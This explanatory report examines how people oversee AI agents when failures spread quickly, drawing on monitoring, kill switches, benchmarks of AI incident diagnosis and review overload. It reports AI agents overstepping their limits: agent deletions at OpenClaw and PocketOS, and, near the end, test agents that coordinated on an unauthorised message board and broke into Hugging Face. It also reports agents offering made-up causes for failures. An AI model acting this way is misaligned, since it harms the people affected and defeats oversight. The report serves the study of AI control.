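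Payments are easier to reverse than most agent actions. Card networks have long had procedures for disputed charges, and Mastercard, which sells a system that lets banks and merchants recognise purchases by agents, argues that this will help them resolve disputes and find fraud. In the example, a refund would return the building firm's money, but the pump manufacturer might already have cut the metal, and the two companies would still have to decide who bears that cost.

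Agents can also leave better records than people. Two buyers who settle a price over the phone may write down only the result, whereas software can record what it read before it ordered. Suppose a shared log had let the building firm trace the delay to the wholesaler in 10 minutes, instead of 75 minutes of reading and phoning. With another 15 minutes to check the shelves, everyone could have known by minute 55 that the shortage was false. That would require all four companies to record their decisions in a compatible form and let the others see them.

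Agents are likely to shorten the window when they replace a human check and the result is immediately binding or hard to reverse. They won't necessarily shorten it when goods move slowly or cancellation is easy. Most trade between agents is too new to tell which case will be more common.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, which Reid and colleagues call a clearance period, gives people time to cancel a deal before it becomes final. In the bearing example, it would have to be fairly long to help. With a one-hour wait, even the last order would become final at minute 88, about half an hour before anyone knew the shortage was false. A four-hour wait would keep the first order open until minute 247, more than an hour after the companies had agreed what to do. With the shared log, one hour would be just enough, provided each company could cancel its own order without asking the others.

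If orders take a long time to become final, the seller has to reserve stock for a buyer who may not want it. A buyer's agent could also order from five sellers and cancel four at the last minute. A cancellation charge would deter this, but it would also discourage people from cancelling an order made by mistake. If each company waits for its own order with a supplier to become final before it promises anything to its customers, a four-hour wait becomes 16 hours along a chain of four.

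A platform could apply the wait only to large or unusual orders. That would cause much less delay overall, but the orders in a cascade may look ordinary.

Reid and colleagues also propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on a market. They expect this to calm feedback loops as well as give people time. A delay does give people time, but it can make feedback loops worse, as with the supervisor whose dashboard was ten minutes out of date. If thousands of agents choose the cheapest insurer on Monday and their switches take effect on Tuesday, the insurer cannot see the rush in time to raise its price. Showing everyone the pending switches would help. Delays of different lengths might also help, since simulated trading agents caused fewer crashes when they did not all decide at the same intervals.

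### Shared monitoring and joint plans

Someone who could see all ten insurers' sales would notice within a few rounds that customers were switching as a group. Reid and colleagues want platforms to collect such data from participants and to pause or slow trading when too many agents do the same thing at once. Having the data would shorten detection and much of the search for the cause.

Companies have good reasons not to hand over the data, since orders reveal their costs, customers and plans. They may be able to share only part of it. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. But those banks had a common interest in catching criminals, whereas an insurer that gains customers from the rush may be less keen to help end it.

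Monitoring also needs someone to run it. A marketplace can watch the agents that trade on it, but on the open internet no operator stands between the two sides. A platform that pauses trading will also sometimes do so by mistake, and honest sellers will lose business.

A joint response plan, in which all participants agree beforehand how they will respond, would shorten a different part of the delay. Reid and colleagues recommend one for data leaks, and a similar plan could save much of the last hour in the bearing example. The four companies could agree that any of them may cancel an order based on false stock data, and that the company with the wrong data pays. They would have to negotiate this before they knew who was likely to make the mistake, when they are most likely to find it fair.

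Such a plan requires staff time, legal fees and regular drills, and it covers only companies that know they are connected. The building firm in the example may never have heard of the wholesaler. Reid and colleagues find that operators have no established forum for acting together when a failure spreads across several platforms. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's trade to contain a failure.

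### Checking authority before a deal

An agent's permission to spend may change while it is negotiating. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the negotiation lasts several days. During that time, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the deal would have caught this.

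Card networks are building checks of this kind. Mastercard says its Verifiable Intent system helps ensure that the customer has authorised an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes Visa and Mastercard competing to control such permissions for payments between businesses. If they adopt incompatible rules, a company may have to support both.

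An automatic check takes little time, but asking a person to confirm every deal brings back the delay the agent was meant to remove. Outside a common platform, there is no reliable way to tell every possible seller that an agent has lost its permission. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem, but an agent that runs for weeks must keep renewing them.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a standard form before they commit, so that their owners or a monitor can spot a mismatch. This could catch a disagreement over what "deadline" means. It would not catch the false shortage, in which all four agents had permission to buy and both sides of every deal understood the terms.

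## Whether time or understanding runs out first

People who study machine-speed failures disagree about whether operators lack time or understanding. Some argue that no operator can respond fast enough to a failure that spreads in seconds, however good the displays, so only automatic protection can stop it. Others argue that operators usually have time but don't understand what they are seeing, so clearer systems and more practice would prevent more harm.

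*SoK* warns of a "speed-oversight gap", which puts it closer to the view that time runs out first. Hochstein is closer to the view that understanding does, as was Bainbridge for all but the fastest failures.

Asking what would have let operators prevent the harm helps to show whether they lacked time or understanding. They ran out of time if having twice as long to act would have been enough, and they lacked understanding if being told the cause at the start would have been enough. Some failures meet both conditions, because people who know the cause need less time.

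### Sorting the cases

In this table, time is ample if people could have prevented much of the harm by acting at an ordinary human pace. The cause is understood if people knew enough about it, beforehand or at the time, to choose a remedy.

| | Cause understood | Cause not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time | The Australian dispatch bot; OpenClaw's email deletions; the four-day search for a list that did not exist | The first hour of the 2003 blackout; Three Mile Island; Knight Capital; the first two hours at Microsoft 365 |
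| Little time | A short circuit on a power line; airliners about to collide; the Iberian blackout once the voltage began to climb | The final cascade in 2003; the last seconds before the 2010 trading pause; the PocketOS deletion |

The second view fits best where people had ample time but did not know the cause. Better displays, joint drills or a precautionary stop could have helped them. Faster automatic protection might also have limited the losses.

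When time is short but engineers understand the cause well enough to know the remedy, they can automate it. Spain's grid operators knew they had to reconnect the shunt reactors, but staff had to switch them by hand. Whether Spain is an example of this kind of failure is debatable, since the operators could not see how close the grid was to collapse.

If time is short and nobody knows the cause of the failure, safeguards have to work without a diagnosis. A cap on losses, an access token that cannot delete anything, and a delay before deletions take effect all limit the harm whatever went wrong.

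In some failures, people had time and knew what was wrong but lacked a control that worked, which neither view explains. Three of the four cases involving bots or agents are of this kind, though four cases are too few to tell us much about how common it is. The remedy is a stop button that does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

The 2003 blackout appears twice because operators had time at first and then ran out of it. If they had better understood what was happening in the first hour, they could have prevented the later cascade, which moved too fast for them to stop.

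### Stopping without a diagnosis

To stop a system as a precaution, someone must suspect trouble, have the authority to halt it and have a working control. The system also needs a safe state to stop in.

In November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures while aircraft already in flight landed. A company can similarly stop giving its agents new tasks while they finish the ones they have started. This works only if the unfinished tasks are not causing the harm.

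False alarms are the most obvious drawback of stopping agents on weak evidence. Suppose stopping a company's agents costs $20,000 in lost work, and letting a real failure run costs $1 million. If stopping would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 2%. But when the chance is just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 stops are false alarms. A manager who has to explain those 49 may start waiting for stronger evidence, even though the stops are worthwhile overall.

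Cheaper stops ease this problem. If the company can prevent the loss by pausing only its agents' payments, at a cost of $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

Confirming that nothing is wrong can also take a long time. In *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's test of its own diagnostic product, AI agents without the product spent up to 7.2 times as much effort on a healthy system as on one with a real fault. They found no clear sign in the raw data that they could stop looking.

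Stopping an agent also strands its users. A customer may have paid for a hotel room that the agent has not yet booked, or need a prescription that it was about to renew. The company can reduce this harm by keeping a phone line or a simpler website open, but then it has to pay staff who are idle most of the time.

Restarting can then cause a second failure. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on repairing live copies of cloud services. In one scenario, a hotel-booking service receives 3,000 requests a second, and any request not answered within 50 milliseconds is retried up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors makes the requests time out, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the strain has passed. If every attempt failed, the 3,000 requests would become 93,000 attempts a second.

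When users all reconnect after a stop, they can cause the same kind of surge, as Microsoft's engineers found when they restarted the company's email gateway. Engineers therefore need to plan how to let traffic back in gradually, which makes the stop last longer.

### Systems with no safe stopped state

Some systems cannot be stopped without causing harm. Shutting down a power grid causes a blackout, and an airliner cannot pause in mid-air. Operators of such systems need a fallback, a simpler way of running the system that people can maintain while they look for the cause of a failure. For example, a water company that uses an AI system to continually adjust its pumps might switch to fixed pump settings, which waste electricity but keep the taps running.

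*SoK* recommends safe fallbacks, limits on what an AI system can change, and ways to reverse its changes. It also notes that essential services must run continuously, with few chances for testing. That makes a fallback hard to rehearse, and staff who have not used the fallback's fixed settings for years may find that those settings can no longer meet demand.

The fallback must also be independent of the fault. If the AI system and the fixed settings both rely on the same faulty water-level sensor, switching to the fixed settings does not help. Where no fallback exists, it is safer to let the AI system advise but not act.

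### Whether AI can supply the missing understanding

An AI system that finds the cause of a failure could help operators who have time to respond but lack an explanation. Results so far range from poor to useful, depending heavily on the test.

OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can find the causes of 335 real failures from logs and other measurements. The best model solved about 11%, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on part of the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 gave fully correct answers in 14.1% of cases, and in 35.9% with rules drawn from failures in a similar system.

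*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from local knowledge. On one company's production faults, coding agents ranked the correct cause first 24% of the time on average, and 74% of the time with software that built up knowledge of the company's systems.

Clark and colleagues tested agents with models from early 2026. The agents correctly diagnosed 38% to 73% of failures and fixed 40% to 79%, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. The fastest agent took a little over six minutes on average.

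Three companies have reported results from their own operations. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that investigates incidents but cannot make repairs. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Anthropic's *Claude on call* covers failures in the systems that test and release the company's code.

| Company | Accuracy | Speed |
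|---|---|---|
| Meta | Exact cause in 45% of scored cases; a useful direction in 60% | First useful hypothesis after 7 minutes (median); 52% less time from detection to mitigation |
| Kuaishou | Right service in 88% and right type of failure in 79% of a test on 300 real failures | 77% less time to find the cause, on average |
| Anthropic | Not reported; the first answer is sometimes wrong | First analysis after 14 minutes (median) |

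Meta's figures are the most informative because Ghosh and colleagues also report where the system helped little. Teams whose experts had written down their methods for the system saw the 52% reduction, while other teams saw reductions of 0% to 10%. The comparison is observational, so differences in staffing or incidents may explain part of the gap.

AI diagnosis mainly helps people who already have time to respond. Knight Capital lost money for 45 minutes, so a hypothesis after seven minutes could have been useful there, though nobody knows whether an AI system would have found the right cause. At PocketOS, a hypothesis after seven minutes would have come far too late.

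Its dependence on past experience is a more serious limit, because people most need help with unfamiliar failures, and those are also the hardest for the agents. In SREGym runs without added disturbances, one agent diagnosed and fixed 64% of problems taken from older benchmarks but 18% of those involving new kinds of failure. Only 13 problems were of the new kinds, and newer models may do better. When the researchers simulated a failing disk, the two agents whose runs they describe blamed the application every time and never suggested checking the disk.

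A wrong explanation may be worse than none, as it was at Three Mile Island. *CloudIR-Bench* found that models given brief incident reports often produce plausible but made-up causes. In one example, a model gave a general fault in a service or database as the cause, when the real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cloud-OpsBench* that GPT-5 named the right cause of a failure without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one simulated service and 29.4% on another. An engineer who receives such an answer still has to check it before making a risky repair.

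Meta's system addresses part of this problem by linking each finding to its evidence. If a query fails or times out, the system does not treat the missing result as a sign that all is well. FirstEnergy's operators made that mistake in 2003 when they trusted screens that showed no alarms.

Understanding a fault is also not enough if the repair takes too long. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated service and injected about 60 faults in an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes. The highest-scoring agent correctly located 49% of the faults but repaired fewer than 2% before they ended. It scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules with no language model came second. This was a stress test of inexpensive agents, with faults arriving much faster than normal and less than $8 spent on the models in each run.

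### AI as first responder

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) proposes that AI agents answer every alert and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. He is building a product to do this. He argues that companies set their alarms to ignore small irregularities because engineers' attention is scarce, but that agents could check thousands of weak signals, such as a queue that is slightly longer than usual for the time of week.

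An agent that read every error message could help people act during the slow phase of a failure. At Knight Capital, it might have noticed the 97 emails before the market opened.

Hochstein, replying to Tane, expects agents to handle many incidents well, but he objects that an AI responder adds another complex system to the one that is failing. A controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, and this complexity makes its behaviour harder for people to predict. He does not expect better models to solve this, because they may become more capable without becoming more like human colleagues.

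To address the confusion that Hochstein predicts, Tane says the agent should hand over its evidence when it calls an engineer. For many repairs, the agent would propose a code change and explain why it is safe, and a person would accept or reject the change. He suggests starting with an agent that can only read data, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

These precautions would make many failures easier to handle, but they work less well if the agent cannot detect when a problem is beyond its ability. In SREGym, agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they found, even when it was an unrelated disturbance. After a wrong diagnosis, one agent averaged 3.8 repair attempts, compared with 1.9 after a correct one. By persisting, agents still fixed 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, but each failed attempt could leave another change for people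 to sort out.

SRE-Marathon provides some direct evidence for Hochstein's concern. Four of the methods left users with worse service than if nobody had intervened when they used one model, but improved service when they used another. A company that changes the model behind its AI responder may therefore need to test the whole system again.

Engineers repairing the service should be able to pause all the AI responders at once, so that the responders don't interfere with their work. But a pause may leave some of the responders' own repairs half finished.

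### Too much to review

Human approval can become a formality when the work grows faster than the time available to check it. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and a person still has to approve every change. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing with the same care would now take eight hours. The company concludes that only AI can keep up with testing code at this pace.

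Reid and colleagues warn about overloaded supervision, and SRE-Marathon gives an idea of the volume involved. As faults accumulated, one agent's incident reports rose from about 13 per run to about 152. It ran roughly every two minutes, so it was filing about 760 reports in ten minutes, whereas ten alarms in ten minutes already count as a flood. No person had to read these reports, but if a company had sent them all to an engineer, the engineer would have faced the same overload as in an alarm flood, with longer messages to read.

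Reviewers can check a sample of actions instead of all of them. Suppose they check one action in 20, chosen at random. If an agent makes the same mistake 60 times, they have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it makes one disastrous mistake, they have a 5% chance of seeing it, and may do so only after the damage is done. Sampling is therefore better suited to repeated small errors than to irreversible acts, which need approval beforehand.

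Reading an agent's reasoning may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Davenport thinks the only reliable answer is to keep groups of agents small, so he wants large swarms outlawed. He points to an incident in which 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately during a test, exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. At ten seconds per item, one person would have needed more than 190 hours to read all the messages and files.

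The agents were not supposed to communicate at all, so any contact between them meant something was wrong. A monitor that detected contact could have triggered a precautionary stop without anyone reading 70,000 items, but only if it covered the channel the agents found, which the test's designers had not intended them to have.

A ban would also prevent valuable work. Davenport himself notes that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A limit of around ten agents would rule out such work even in a well-isolated system, but would still let nine agents access a company's bank account.

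In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he used to think that people would have to organise groups of agents much as managers organise a company, but now thinks that AI can learn to do this itself. That would spare people much of the planning, but they might then know less about which agent was responsible for what. In an emergency, they would depend more on a control that stops the whole group.
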